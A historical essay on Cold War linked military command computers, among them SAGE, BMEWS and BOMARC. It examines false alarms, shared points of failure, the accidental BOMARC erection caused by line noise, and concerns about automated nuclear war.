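# Linking military command computers in the Cold War, and the fears of cascading failure and automated war

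## What linked command computers did and what could go wrong

During the Cold War the United States, and later the Soviet Union, joined radars, computers and command posts into networks so that commanders could see a nuclear attack coming and respond within minutes. These networks were part of command and control, the people, procedures and equipment that commanders use to learn what is happening and direct their forces. Command and control includes the early warning system, which consists of the satellites, radars, computers and communication lines that detect and report a missile or bomber attack. Engineers, strategists and novelists came to fear that a small fault might spread through a network, that two rival networks might trigger each other's responses, or that the machines might leave their operators with nothing to decide.

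NORAD, headquartered in Colorado, is the joint US-Canadian command that assesses warnings of attack on North America. Strategic Air Command (SAC), headquartered in Nebraska, ran the US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles until 1992.

### From the sensor to the forces

US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the American warning system in 1980. Readers can follow a single warning from end to end in their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), which divides the system into sensors, computers with their communication lines, and command posts.

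If a Soviet crew fired an intercontinental missile, an American satellite would soon detect the heat of the rocket motor, and the system would compare the heat pattern with those of earlier Soviet launches. Several minutes later, the three large radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), in Greenland, Alaska and northern England, would detect the missile itself and track it. According to *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a history written for the Defense Department, BMEWS could also roughly count the warheads and estimate where and when they would land. Because the satellite sensed heat and the radars sensed echoes, a natural event that fooled the satellite would probably not fool the radars.

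The sensor readings then went to four command posts: NORAD, SAC, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and its alternate at Fort Ritchie in Maryland. In 1980 the satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to all four. The other sensors reported only to NORAD, whose computers analysed the data and sent the results to the other three posts. The process was automatic up to this point.

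People decided how to respond to what appeared on the display. If a reading was ambiguous or threatening, duty officers at the four posts held a missile display conference, and NORAD's commander judged whether the data showed a threat to North America. In 1979 the posts held 1,544 routine missile display conferences and another 78 on detections that might have threatened the continent. If the commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could order first steps to protect the forces. The last stage was a missile attack conference, which included the president.

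SAC could act without waiting for all this. Its duty controller could send bomber crews to their aircraft and have them start their engines, which Hart and Goldwater defend as prudent because aircraft on the ground have very few minutes to get away. SAC could also launch the bombers under what it called positive control. They would fly to a point outside enemy territory and turn back unless they received a "go code", a short coded order to attack. Missiles could not be recalled after launch. In a squadron of 50 Minutemen, the main American land-based missile of the late 1960s, any two of the five underground launch centres could fire all 50. The decision to use nuclear weapons stayed with the president.

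### The time available

Emergency planners in the 1950s could reasonably assume three hours or more of warning. The Distant Early Warning (DEW) Line, a chain of radars across the Arctic edge of the continent, was meant to give at least two hours' notice even of supersonic bombers. Intercontinental missiles cut the warning to minutes. They took about 30 minutes to arrive, and some of that time passed before any radar could detect them. The BMEWS radars gave about 15 minutes' warning, and the warning satellites that entered service in 1971 were expected to give perhaps 27. Missiles launched from submarines near the coast had an even shorter flight, and the radars that the Air Force adapted in the 1960s to detect them gave three to seven minutes' warning.

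The forces needed part of the warning time to react. Wainstein and colleagues report that SAC planned on 45 days to go to war in the late 1940s, but only 15 minutes by the early 1960s. At best, it could get its whole alert force of bombers off the ground in 11 minutes. BMEWS provided 15 minutes of warning, which left about four for the radar, NORAD and SAC to establish that the attack was real. SAC wanted sending the alert to take no more than a minute and a half. A submarine attack would have given less than eight minutes of warning, and at ordinary readiness only 14 per cent of the alert bombers could take off within eight minutes.

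### Why planners wanted the links

The first argument for linking command computers was speed. In 1957 SAC installed a computer in its underground control centre to keep track of its aircraft, but staff still gathered and posted much of the information by hand. The information was an hour and a half out of date on average, and six hours in extreme cases. SAC's commander called it "historical data" and thought it useless in the missile age. Three months after the computer arrived, SAC asked for a set of computers, connected by secure lines, at its own headquarters and those of its subordinate air forces.

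Planners also wanted everyone to work from the same information. *The World Wide Military Command and Control System* (Pearson, 2000) describes how the Army, Navy and Air Force had each built communications for their own missions, with different equipment, frequencies and message formats. In some places two services ran nearly identical stations side by side. The World Wide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS), a US collection of sensors, command posts, computers and communications begun in 1962, was meant to fix this. Its planners asked for systems that were compatible, responsive and able to survive an attack, though Pearson thinks these words were often little more than slogans in practice.

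Links also made cross-checks possible. Somebody has to see both the satellite and radar reports in time to use one to correct the other. For submarine-launched missiles, the 1980 network gave duty officers at SAC and the Pentagon two separate calculations to compare, one direct from the sensors and one from NORAD.

The argument that linked computers would help command survive an attack was harder to defend. In February 1961 Robert McNamara, the new Secretary of Defense, told the White House that the loss of a dozen sites or fewer could cut the nuclear forces off from all high-level command. Planners therefore wanted spare command posts, some in aircraft, with enough communications for a surviving post to take over. That month SAC began keeping a general and a small staff in the air around the clock. But computers and telephone lines were easy targets too. Defense Department officials asked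 why SAC should have an expensive computer network if the first Soviet missiles were likely to destroy it. SAC answered that peacetime training and exercises alone would justify the cost, but this did not persuade them.

The links came in stages. The table leaves out many smaller connections. Its entries for 1960 and 1970 draw on Wainstein and colleagues, and most of the 1980 entry draws on Hart and Goldwater.

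| By | What was linked to what | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Air-defence radars to the computers of SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), the network that directed North American air defence from 1958; the BMEWS radar in Greenland to NORAD, with displays for SAC on the way | Only one missile-warning radar site in service, and no system to detect missiles from submarines |
| 1970 | All three BMEWS radars to NORAD, and from there to SAC, the Pentagon and its alternate; radio receivers in Europe that sensed missile launches to the same four posts | Submarine-missile radars only partly in service; no operational warning satellites |
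| 1980 | Satellites and Pave Paws radars to all four command posts; other missile sensors to NORAD, and NORAD to the other three; command-post computers to one another through the WWMCCS Intercomputer Network (WIN) | Data from BMEWS reached SAC and the Pentagon only by way of NORAD |

WIN grew out of a prototype called PWIN. Both used packet switching, which sends data as small addressed blocks that each node passes on towards the destination. WIN carried information between headquarters and was separate from the lines that carried missile warnings.

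### What could go wrong

The most familiar danger is a cascading failure, in which a fault in one part of a network causes other parts to fail. How far it spreads depends largely on how tightly the parts are coupled. In a tightly coupled system, the connections are so fast and direct that there is little time or slack to stop a fault. Cars driving bumper to bumper at speed are tightly coupled, so when the first one brakes, the drivers behind have no room to react. The warning chain was tightly coupled on purpose, because it was meant to save minutes and slack would have used them up.

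Backups are the usual protection against failure, but several supposedly independent backups may all depend on one component, called a shared point of failure, as when a family keeps the car key and both spares on the same ring. NORAD's computers in 1980 had something close to one. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, describes a communications segment that received, formatted and routed every message in and out of the headquarters. The segment had one computer handling live data and another running as a backup, but GAO still called it the "single most critical element" of the whole installation because everything went through it. The satellite and the BMEWS radars were independent sensors, but an officer at SAC who wanted to check what the satellite had detected against the radars depended on NORAD's equipment to do so.

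Two opposed warning systems may also create danger by reacting to each other, even when every part works. One side takes a precaution, the other side's sensors detect it, and the other side responds with its own, giving the first side more reason to be afraid. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. The sensors detected real missiles, and the path of one looked unusual enough for the American posts to call a threat assessment conference, the level at which officers may begin to ready forces. This was half of the loop. To complete it, Soviet sensors would have had to detect an American response, and Soviet commanders would have had to act on it.

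Both dangers become much worse under launch on warning, which means firing missiles on sensor reports of an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. This keeps the missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but risks launching them on a false alert from a sensor, a computer or a person. As early as 1960, a study group working for the Air Force advised against a strategy of quick reaction to warning, because the warning might not come, or might be false and set off a "retaliation" for an attack that had not happened. The group preferred forces and command posts that could survive a first strike, so that nobody would have to rush a response. Such forces were expensive, and it was never clear that anyone could build command posts that would survive.

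The remaining fear is that people keep the formal authority to decide but lose the real power to do so. This can happen when they have too little time or too little choice. Wainstein and colleagues describe the US war plan of 1961 as one that fixed targets, weapons and timing in advance, so that a single short order would set the whole plan in motion and nobody could stop it afterwards. The president could decide whether to give the order, but little else. Officials of the incoming Kennedy administration called the result "spasm war" and looked for alternatives.

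Trust in the equipment can have a similar effect, because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is known as automation bias. Early warning crews sometimes had the opposite problem. When SAC bombers tested the DEW Line in 1958, the automatic alarm on the main search radar went off about 9,750 times, and only 14 per cent of those alarms appeared to be genuine. Another type of radar gave up to four false alarms a minute, until its operators lost confidence in it.

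Hart and Goldwater thought the danger of losing control was remote. They wrote that the United States depended on its warning computers but that the computers did not control it, because trained people judged the data at every step and only they could order action. This describes the procedure correctly, and the conferences of 1979 and 1980 support it up to the threat assessment stage, which they reached four times. No missile attack conference had ever taken place, so there was no experience of how a president would decide with a warning on the screen and a few minutes left.

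## SAGE and the first linked air-defence computers, 1951 to 1963

SAGE, the first large network of command computers, directed the defence of North America against bombers. It collected radar data, tracked aircraft and guided interceptors towards them. Unlike the missile warning networks that followed, which only informed commanders, SAGE also carried launch commands to missiles with nuclear warheads, so a fault in the network could in principle fire one.

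SAGE's computer began as part of a flight simulator, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) started building for the US Navy in 1944. The engineer Jay Forrester turned the project into Whirlwind, a digital computer fast enough to keep up with events as they happened, which cost about ten times as much as most other computers of the period. The historian Paul Edwards told the story at an evening with SAGE veterans, transcribed in the Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998). The Navy was about to cut Whirlwind's budget by 90 percent when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. George Valley, an MIT professor studying air defence for the Air Force, then took over the machine. MIT drew up the plan for SAGE in 1951 and 1952 and tested the idea on Cape Cod in 1953. The first centre went into service at McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey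 in June 1958.

### From the radar to the interceptor

SAGE divided the continent into sectors. A direction centre ran each one from a windowless concrete building that housed an AN/FSQ-7, a computer with almost 60,000 vacuum tubes. *A Data Processing System for Air Defense*, which the centres handed to visitors, explains how the work flowed. Three of the system's designers, Everett, Zraket and Bennington, wrote the paper.

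Radars on land, ships, aircraft and platforms at sea reported what they detected. The long-range radars sent digital pulses over ordinary telephone lines, at 1,300 pulses a second. Smaller radars filled the gaps between them, and an operator removed unwanted echoes from their picture by hand. According to IBM's *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7 Combat Direction Central and AN/FSQ-8 Combat Control Central* (1959), the manufacturer's manual, each echo appeared on a screen as a blue flash, which a light sensor above the screen picked up for the computer. If the echo came from a hill, the operator painted over the spot with a liquid that blocked blue light.

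At the centre, a rotating magnetic drum stored incoming messages with their arrival times, and the computer collected them in batches. Its program converted all the radar reports to positions on a single map and calculated each aircraft's position and speed. Each part of the program ran at least once a minute, and many ran every few seconds. The computer also compared the tracks with the flight plans that civil and military pilots had to file, and notified staff when an aircraft left its planned course.

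When an aircraft flew out of a sector, that sector's computer automatically sent its track to the neighbouring centre, a process known as crosstelling. Several centres shared a telephone line, so every message carried an address, and each centre accepted only messages addressed to it or to all centres. A higher-level combat centre received a summary from all the sectors below it and could shift weapons between them.

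People, rather than the computer, identified doubtful aircraft and chose weapons. More than a hundred officers and airmen worked in each centre, most of them at consoles. They selected targets on the screen with a light gun, a sensor with a pistol grip and trigger. A weapons director assigned each target to an intercept director, who then sent up a fighter or launched a missile. When someone at the Computer Museum History Center asked whether SAGE could launch by itself, Les Earnest, an engineer who had worked on it, said that it could not and that a launch always required people at two levels. Edwards added that the designers had considered automatic launch.

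Finally, the computer calculated a course and sent it to the interceptor, at first through a controller who read it out over the radio and later by a digital link to a display in the cockpit. Earnest recalled that one contractor built the transmitters for this link and another built the receivers. The specification gave the number of bits for each item but not which bit to send first. The contractors chose opposite orders, and one had to redesign its equipment.

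### Two computers in one building

Everett and his co-authors wrote that if the computer stopped, the sector had no air defence. Each centre therefore had two complete AN/FSQ-7s. One handled the live data while the other stood by, underwent maintenance or checked the first machine's work. Several times a minute, the active machine copied changes in the air picture to a drum that the standby machine could read. Without those copies, the standby machine would have started with an empty screen, which Everett and his co-authors thought as crippling as losing both computers. Staff usually started the switchover by hand. It took a few seconds, and the operators hardly noticed it.

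Pairing the computers dealt with the most likely trouble, a failed tube or circuit. Earnest guessed in 1998 that a single machine ran for perhaps a couple of days between failures, while Edwards put total downtime at one to ten hours a year. James Wong, one of the programmers, had heard a lower figure of 98 per cent reliability, which would mean about a week of downtime a year. If both computers in a centre failed, neighbouring centres could cover its sector.

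Some equipment, such as the consoles and the receivers on individual telephone lines, had no duplicate. The designers accepted this because losing one console or receiver would remove only part of the air picture. The second computer did not protect against a mistake in the air-defence program, because the standby machine would run the same program when it took over. Both machines stood on the same floor, so one bomb would destroy them both.

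### The BOMARC missile and its test switch

BOMARC was a pilotless interceptor built by Boeing. A rocket launched it, and a ramjet carried it at high altitude to the area near a bomber. It depended on guidance from the ground until its own radar took over for the final dive. The Air Force decided in November 1956 to arm it only with nuclear warheads, according to *Interceptor Missiles in Air Defense 1944-1964*, the official history by Air Defense Command (ADC). ADC was the Air Force command responsible for protecting the continent against bombers.

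Each missile lay in its own shelter. When SAGE sent a fire command by telephone line, the shelter roof rolled back and the missile rose upright. It then launched if it had also received a full set of guidance commands.

Thirty years later, Earnest (1989) disclosed two faults in this arrangement in *SAGE-BOMARC risks*, a post to an internet forum on computer failures. He had worked on SAGE from 1956 to 1960, and his group was responsible for connecting BOMARC to it.

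The first fault was in a safety check. Boeing's engineers wanted to confirm that each missile's electronics responded properly to launch commands, so they provided a switch with "test" and "operate" positions. In the test position, the equipment generated artificial launch commands and blocked the missile from erecting or firing. But the missile's control system still registered the commands and remained ready to launch. If someone turned the switch back to "operate" without first resetting every tested missile individually, all of them would have erected and launched at once. One of Earnest's colleagues noticed this while reviewing the design, and Boeing soon changed it.

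Air Defense Command worried about accidents like this. Ray's *Nuclear Armament*, another of the command's official histories, sorts the risks into equipment faults, human errors and deliberate misuse, and attributes more than half of accidents to human error. The test switch combined a design fault with an easy human error, because a technician had only to forget one step of a routine check. Ray also writes that an "accidental war" was a remote possibility that the command could not rule out. The immediate danger from a BOMARC launched by mistake was a nuclear accident in or near North America, since even the longer-range model had a design range of only 440 miles and could not have reached the Soviet Union.

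### The noise on the dead lines

Earnest found the second fault when he had to persuade a government board that BOMARC was safe enough to carry nuclear warheads. He had to show that the chance of equipment failures launching a missile on any given day was below a very small limit, and that no single deranged person could launch one.

Two telephone lines ran from the SAGE centre to each missile site, by different routes so that one blast or breakdown would be unlikely to cut both. (In 1961, warning lines in another Cold War network that were meant to back each other up turned out to pass through one relay station.) A device at the missile site monitored the main line and switched to the other if the first failed. The designers had not allowed for both lines failing together. In that case the device stayed connected to the second dead line, and the amplifiers boosted the electrical noise on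 it until the equipment treated it as random bits.

Random bits will eventually form any pattern, including a fire command. Earnest and his colleagues calculated that a fire command would appear after a little over two minutes on average.

By a rough calculation, the fire command was equivalent to a pattern of about 17 bits. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, a particular pattern of *k* bits appears at any given place in the stream with a probability of 1 in 2^*k*, so the average wait for it is roughly 2^*k* bits. (Patterns that overlap with themselves, such as a row of ones, can take up to twice as long.) At 1,300 bits a second, two minutes of noise contains 156,000 bits, which is close to 2^17, or 131,072.

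| Length of pattern | Average wait in random bits at 1,300 a second |
|---|---|
| 10 bits | 0.8 seconds |
| 17 bits | 1 minute 41 seconds |
| 20 bits | 13 minutes |
| 30 bits | 10 days |
| 40 bits | 27 years |

The real command may have been longer or shorter. Earnest's figure was for a command to any one of the missiles at a site. If a site had 56 missiles, each with its own address, any of 56 patterns would have worked, and each could have been about 23 bits long. The estimate also assumes that the receiver checked for a command starting at every bit. Keesler Technical Training Center's *Output System* (1967), an Air Force textbook on a later version of the equipment, gives the same line speed but allots 92 pulses to each message. A receiver that checked only once per message would have made about 1,700 checks in two minutes, which corresponds to a pattern of 11 bits.

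The missile still needed guidance commands for direction, speed and altitude, and it aborted if it did not receive them all within a limited time after the fire command. This was good protection because, as the table shows, every additional bit that has to be right doubles the wait. Earnest's group concluded that noise was extremely unlikely to produce a complete set in time, so the missile would rise out of its shelter and go no further. Earnest called his report "Inadvertent erection of the IM-99A", using the official name of the first BOMARC model.

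According to Earnest, this happened about two weeks after the report came out, when both lines failed at a BOMARC site in Maryland, near Washington. A missile rose into launch position, began its launch sequence and then aborted, badly frightening the staff. The Air Force put Earnest in charge of a committee from MIT and the telephone company AT&T to fix the fault. The simple remedy was to make the equipment disconnect when both lines were bad.

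A launch needed approval from people at two levels, but this gave no protection here because they sat in the direction centre. The noise entered the system at the missile's end of the line, where no approval was needed.

### How far the records support Earnest

Earnest was writing from memory in 1989. He told the same story in 1998, again giving the figures of two minutes and two weeks, and placed the event in "suburban Washington, D.C." His second account does not independently confirm the first, and the location is doubtful. ADC lists the eight American BOMARC bases that went into operation, and none was in Maryland. The nearest to Washington was Langley, in Virginia.

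The same history does record a very similar event on 29 July 1959, when a crew in Florida was preparing to fire three test missiles together and two of them rose upright six seconds too early. The crew cancelled the launch. Investigators traced the premature command to noise from a faulty rectifier, a power-supply part, at a microwave relay station in Chipley. They replaced the rectifier.

This is good evidence for Earnest's central point, that BOMARC equipment could treat noise as a command to erect, but it does not confirm the rest of his account. The Florida missiles were on a test range with a countdown under way, and the noise came from one faulty component, not two dead lines. There may have been two incidents, or Earnest may have misremembered where and how a single one took place. Earnest is the only source for the test switch fault, though a fault that engineers found on paper and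 promptly corrected would leave little trace.

BOMARC's usual problem was that it failed to work when needed. SAGE first tried to control one in August 1958, but the computer received confused radar returns and could not guide it properly. A backup control system took over, but the missile did not respond and flew on until it ran out of fuel, falling into the Atlantic about 180 miles from the launch site. Eight days later SAGE guided another to a direct hit on a target aircraft, and in September 1959 BOMARCs destroyed two supersonic targets. Even so, the 1959 tests in Florida suggested that only about one ready missile in ten would launch and reach its target. When McGuire declared its BOMARC squadron operational that September, the local commander said he had "reasonable confidence" that one missile could be fired and guided to a target. The accident that did destroy a nuclear warhead, a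 fire at McGuire in June 1960, began with a burst helium tank. It did not involve SAGE and caused no nuclear explosion.

### The case for central control and the case against

The Air Force had serious reasons for wanting a single picture of the whole air battle. Everett and colleagues point out that air defence in the mid-1950s still handled information much as it had in the Second World War, although aircraft were far faster. To use weapons sensibly, a commander had to know about the whole attack and what the weapons already in the air had achieved. Otherwise several fighters might chase one bomber while other bombers got through. Edwards notes that the best air defence on record, in the Battle of Britain, shot down about 10 per cent of the attackers, which would have been far too few against nuclear bombers. He also thought nuclear command had to be centralised so that nobody could act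 alone with a nuclear weapon.

Earnest came to think that SAGE would have worked only in peacetime, mainly because an enemy could jam its radars. Attacking bombers could transmit radio noise and drop decoys, and the radars would then lose the distance to their targets and much of the direction. The tracking program could not work without this information. In his first week, Earnest asked a colleague who specialised in radar data what SAGE did when it was jammed, and the colleague replied, "Well, we shut down." Later modifications helped somewhat, but Earnest believed that a much simpler system would have coped better. Edwards agreed that SAGE was easy to jam, and said that its testers had fudged many of the tests.

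The buildings were another weakness. MIT had recommended putting the centres underground, far from cities and bases. The Pentagon chose concrete buildings above ground because they were cheaper, and Air Defense Command put many of them on SAC's bomber bases because, according to Earnest, SAC had the best officers' clubs. Soviet planners would have attacked those bases first even without the centres there.

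Other sources support the complaint better than the explanation. Volmar's *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (2019), a history dissertation based partly on Air Force records, confirms that every direction centre stood on a major air base. IBM gives a different reason: the host base supplied the centre with housing, heating, maintenance and other services, although its list of necessary facilities does include an officers' club.

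The Air Force recognised that the centres were vulnerable and planned a set of "super combat centres" hundreds of feet underground, with smaller transistorised computers. It suspended the programme late in 1959, when digging had begun at only one site, in Ontario. In 1962 it planned a partial return to local control, with simple manual command posts at some of the radar stations that would take over if missiles destroyed the local SAGE centre before the bombers arrived.

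Earnest's group had already proposed something similar. The Air Force asked it to study the F-109, a fast fighter whose radar could find distant bombers with little help from the ground. The group suggested scattering interceptors over many civil and military airfields, where they could go on fighting after SAGE was gone. The Air Force did not want this answer, so it had a colonel write a rebuttal and insisted that anyone who asked for the study receive the rebuttal too. Earnest is the only source for this story, and scattered fighters would have had trouble dividing targets among themselves. But the proposal addressed the loss of a whole SAGE centre, which a second computer in the same building could not.

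The threat of intercontinental missiles led the Air Force to scale back SAGE and BOMARC. By March 1960 its witnesses were telling Congress that the two systems could do nothing against such missiles, and they proposed cutting BOMARC from 18 bases to 10. The 1955 schedule had called for 46 SAGE direction centres, but the Air Force built 22. Five SAGE sites had closed by the time the last one opened in 1963. Volmar cites an estimate of $11 billion for the project's total cost.

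### The systems modelled on SAGE

SAGE had more influence as a model than as a defence. Generals, officials and members of Congress toured the centres, where operators sat at rows of screens in dim blue light, and Earnest thought the visitors left convinced that this was the proper way to run a war. SAC wanted its own version, and its request for linked computers led to the Strategic Air Command Control System, known by its project number, 465L. Earnest attributed SAC's request to rivalry and claimed that there was little for the system to do. That seems unfair, given how out of date SAC's hand-posted information was. He also suggested that the phrase "command and control" caught on because the two words happened to be next to each other in the system's name.

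By the end of the 1950s the Air Force had begun nearly two dozen such systems, and Volmar finds that most of them descended from SAGE in some way. He explains this with the "garbage-can model" from the sociology of organisations. In this model, problems and solutions arise separately inside a large organisation and are matched partly by chance, so a solution may appear before anyone has a clear problem for it. Computers were a solution with money and prestige behind them. Volmar argues that each system seemed reasonable to the organisation that used it, but that together they did not provide a defence against all-out nuclear war.

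Earnest's best example is 438L, a system for handling military intelligence. IBM built a database for SAC headquarters with a large computer and about 30 tape drives. Clerks had to enter, check and correct each report before the computer could use it, so the database was always several days behind. In the old manual system, the sergeant on duty often knew the answers to likely questions by heart. After some months, managers discovered that nobody was asking the computer anything. Senior staff ordered every duty officer to ask it at least two questions per shift, and some months later the total was exactly twice the number of shifts.

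Cases like this led Earnest to criticize "top-down" design in general, in which engineers plan an entire system at once and build all its levels together. He wanted them to start with the smallest useful task, prove that a computer did it better than people, and only then connect it to others. He complained that contracts for the new systems usually set no measurable standard of performance, so a project could count as a success merely for automating something. He accepted that SAGE itself had to be designed from the top down, because nothing like it had existed before.

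Earnest's verdict that none of the Air Force's systems of the early 1960s did its job as well as the manual one it replaced was too sweeping. Gene Fucci, an engineer on the Air Force's satellite programmes, objected that the systems for controlling satellites had worked well. Earnest replied that he knew little about those and meant only the dozens he did know, and by 1998 he was citing satellite control as an exception. The Defense Department continued planning on a larger scale with WWMCCS. Earnest worked on that too, but left in 1965, partly because its planners were again trying to design the whole system at once.

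## False alarms, shared weak points and Baran's distributed network, 1960 to 1967

The first BMEWS missile-warning radar station, at Thule in Greenland, began limited operation on 1 October 1960 and caused a false alert four days later. Officers at SAC or NORAD suspected an attack again in November 1961, when their lines went dead; in October 1962, when radar operators mistook a test for a real launch; and in May 1967, when a solar storm disturbed the radars. During the same years, Paul Baran designed a communications network that would keep working after an enemy had destroyed much of it. He was an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force.

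### The moon over Greenland

Thule had four search radars, each with a reflector larger than a football field. Ray's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964* explains that each radar swept two fan-shaped beams across the sky, one at 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7. A computer would use the echoes to estimate a missile's path and predict where it would land, to within 300 miles. The Air Force also wanted tracking radars, steerable dishes that could follow a single object and so reduce false alarms, but it was short of money, and Thule did not have one until July 1961.

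On 5 October 1960 the station at Thule picked up echoes from the moon in one of its radar fans and misidentified them as a possible missile threat. Radar measures distance by timing echoes. An echo from the edge of Thule's range, about 2,500 nautical miles away, returns in roughly three hundredths of a second, while one from the moon takes two and a half seconds. By then the radar has sent many more pulses, so the equipment may match the moon's echo to a later pulse and calculate a distance of only a few thousand miles. Engineers later improved the filters that reject unwanted echoes.

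Accounts of the incident have become more dramatic over time. According to Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, the signals that reached NORAD indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Wainstein and colleagues give a much calmer account, in which the system predicted no points of impact and both NORAD and SAC treated the alarm as false. They do not record how long it lasted. Fryklund (1962), in *4-Minute Nightmare*, a *Washington Star* report on a later incident, mentions a signal of only one missile but adds that SAC responded quickly. Wright's figure is not impossible, since a computer can assign high certainty to a reading that officers have good reason to doubt. But Fryklund wrote only 18 months after the incident, and Wainstein and colleagues worked from official records.

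### Four minutes without lines

Fryklund's main subject was the outage of 24 November 1961, which SAC and the Pentagon had kept secret for four months. At about 5 a.m., lights on a board in SAC's underground headquarters near Omaha showed a problem at both BMEWS stations then in service, Thule in Greenland and Clear in Alaska. Officers tried to check with air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs and found those lines dead too.

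An attacker would have had good reason to destroy the radars first, and the Soviet Union and the West were in a crisis over Berlin. But American intelligence had no reports of Soviet preparations for an attack, and it believed that the Soviet Union had too few missiles and bombers to do more than damage the United States and bring about its own destruction.

Without waiting for an explanation, General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, picked up the red telephone that connected him to every SAC base and ordered the alert bombers to taxi to the runways and be ready to take off. The lines came back after just over four minutes, and the radars proved unharmed. SAC let the bombers keep moving as a precaution, and 12½ minutes after the first order, half of its bomber force was waiting to take off. Power then returned them to routine alert.

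The lines meant to back each other up all passed through one point, and the failure occurred there. The Air Force had been more careful further north. Ray describes two separate routes from Thule to Colorado Springs. One used 1,950 miles of submarine cable to Newfoundland and then a chain of microwave towers. The other, which had come fully into service just ten weeks before the outage, bounced radio signals off the lower atmosphere to Baffin Island and on to Labrador. But the Air Force had rejected a plan to send missile data straight from the radars to SAC, as Wainstein and colleagues report, so SAC received and checked its warnings over the same lines from Colorado.

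Officials refused to reveal the exact cause in 1962, and later accounts disagree about it. Phillips's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War*, which relies mainly on a book by the political scientist Scott Sagan, attributes the failure to an overheated motor at a relay station in Colorado. The blog Disaster-Wise (2014) cites a telephone technician's error at a microwave link on Black Forest Road, near Colorado Springs. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* cites a switch belonging to the telephone company AT&T. These accounts may each describe part of one event, since a technician might have caused a motor or a switch to fail. All three agree with Fryklund that one fault in one place cut every line.

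Phillips adds that SAC reached a B-52 flying near Thule, whose crew radioed the radar stations and confirmed that nobody had attacked. Fryklund does not mention this, but it is compatible with his account. Phillips also relays a more alarming recollection from a technician at Plattsburgh Air Force Base, who said the order first arrived as an "Alpha" alert, which supposedly meant flying directly to the targets. The technician recalled that a correction then reduced it to "Cocoa", which meant waiting on the runway with engines running.

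This is probably a misunderstanding. In *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* (2016), Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues quote a list of SAC's exercise codes. Alpha, the lowest level, only sent crews to their aircraft. Coco sent the bombers to the runway, and Delta sent them into the air. If SAC used the same codes for real alerts, the second message raised the alert level and matched the order Fryklund describes.

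Fryklund's account relies on officials who wanted to show that the safeguards had worked. They pointed out that even with the bombers in the air under positive control, SAC would have had at least two hours to check the alarm. SAC was also pleased to learn that it could get half its bombers ready in under 15 minutes, which some of its officers had doubted.

### What a shared station does to the odds

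The place where SAC's lines met was a shared point of failure, which can greatly increase the time that all lines are down together. Suppose each of two lines is down 1 per cent of the time. If the faults are independent, both are down together for 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or 0.01 per cent, which is about 53 minutes a year. If both lines pass through one relay station that causes all their faults, they always fail together, and SAC has no line for 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year.

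Most real pairs of lines fall in between. If the shared station is down for a fraction *s* of the time, and the rest of each line is independently down for a fraction *r*, both lines are down at the same time for a fraction *s* + (1 − *s*)*r*² of the time. The table keeps each line's total downtime at 1 per cent and varies how much of it comes from the shared station.

| Part of each line's downtime caused by the shared station | Two lines, both down | Three lines, all down |
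|---|---|---|
| None | 53 minutes a year | 32 seconds a year |
| One tenth | 9.5 hours a year | 8.8 hours a year |
| Half | 44 hours a year | 44 hours a year |
| All | 88 hours a year | 88 hours a year |

A third line cuts total outage a hundredfold if the lines are independent, but it hardly helps once even a tenth of the failures come from a shared station. Baran (1962) argued more generally in *On Distributed Communications Networks* that adding backups one by one can bring an exponential gain, provided that disturbances affect each one more or less independently.

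Mistakenly believing that backup circuits are independent also makes an accident look like an attack. SAC's officers had good reason to think that they could not lose contact with both the radars and the Colorado headquarters by chance, because in theory the duplicate circuits ruled that out. Their trust in the backups made a total failure more suspicious.

A single event can disable backups that share no equipment. Phillips describes three ways NORAD could learn that Thule was intact in 1968: a direct radio link, a "bomb alarm" that detected the flash of a nuclear explosion, and messages relayed by a B-52 flying nearby. In January that year, the B-52 caught fire and crashed seven miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its nuclear weapons went off but caused no nuclear explosion. Phillips argues that if one had occurred, the bomb alarm would have shown red and both radio links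 would have gone dead, just as in a Soviet attack.

### A test tape and a solar storm

BMEWS faced north and would have missed any missile fired from Cuba, so during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 the military hurried other radars into service, sometimes before the planned overlap between them was ready. On the morning of 28 October, the last day of the crisis, operators at a radar in Moorestown, New Jersey, were running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon, and the combination confused them. Just before 9 a.m. they told NORAD by voice line that they expected a missile to land 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02.

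NORAD alerted its whole command. The predicted time passed without an explosion, and Moorestown then explained the mistake, so the alarm lasted only minutes. Phillips, again following Sagan, gives two reasons why nobody corrected it sooner. The overlapping radars that could have shown that Moorestown was wrong were not operating, and the facility that normally told the station about passing satellites had been reassigned for the duration of the crisis. NORAD could only wait to see whether Tampa exploded, which would be too late for anyone who plans to launch on warning.

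The same evening a radar at Laredo, which had just started operating, reported another satellite as two possible missiles over Georgia. NORAD thought the report came from Moorestown, which it considered more reliable, and Moorestown did not correct it. Again no impact followed. Test data appeared on live displays again in 1979, when officers at four command posts mistook a simulated attack for a real one.

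The disturbance of 23 May 1967 came from the sun. A group of sunspots produced three flares between 18:05 and 23:00 Greenwich time, along with a burst of radio noise. At 606 megahertz the noise reached 373,000 solar flux units, the standard measure of the sun's radio output, which was the highest figure recorded until then. A burst of 1,000 units can start to interfere with a modern mobile-phone station whose antenna points at a low sun. The BMEWS radars worked at 440 megahertz. Nobody measured the noise at that frequency, but Knipp and colleagues are virtually certain it was extremely strong there too. The sun was low at all three radar sites, and almost directly in front of the radars at Thule.

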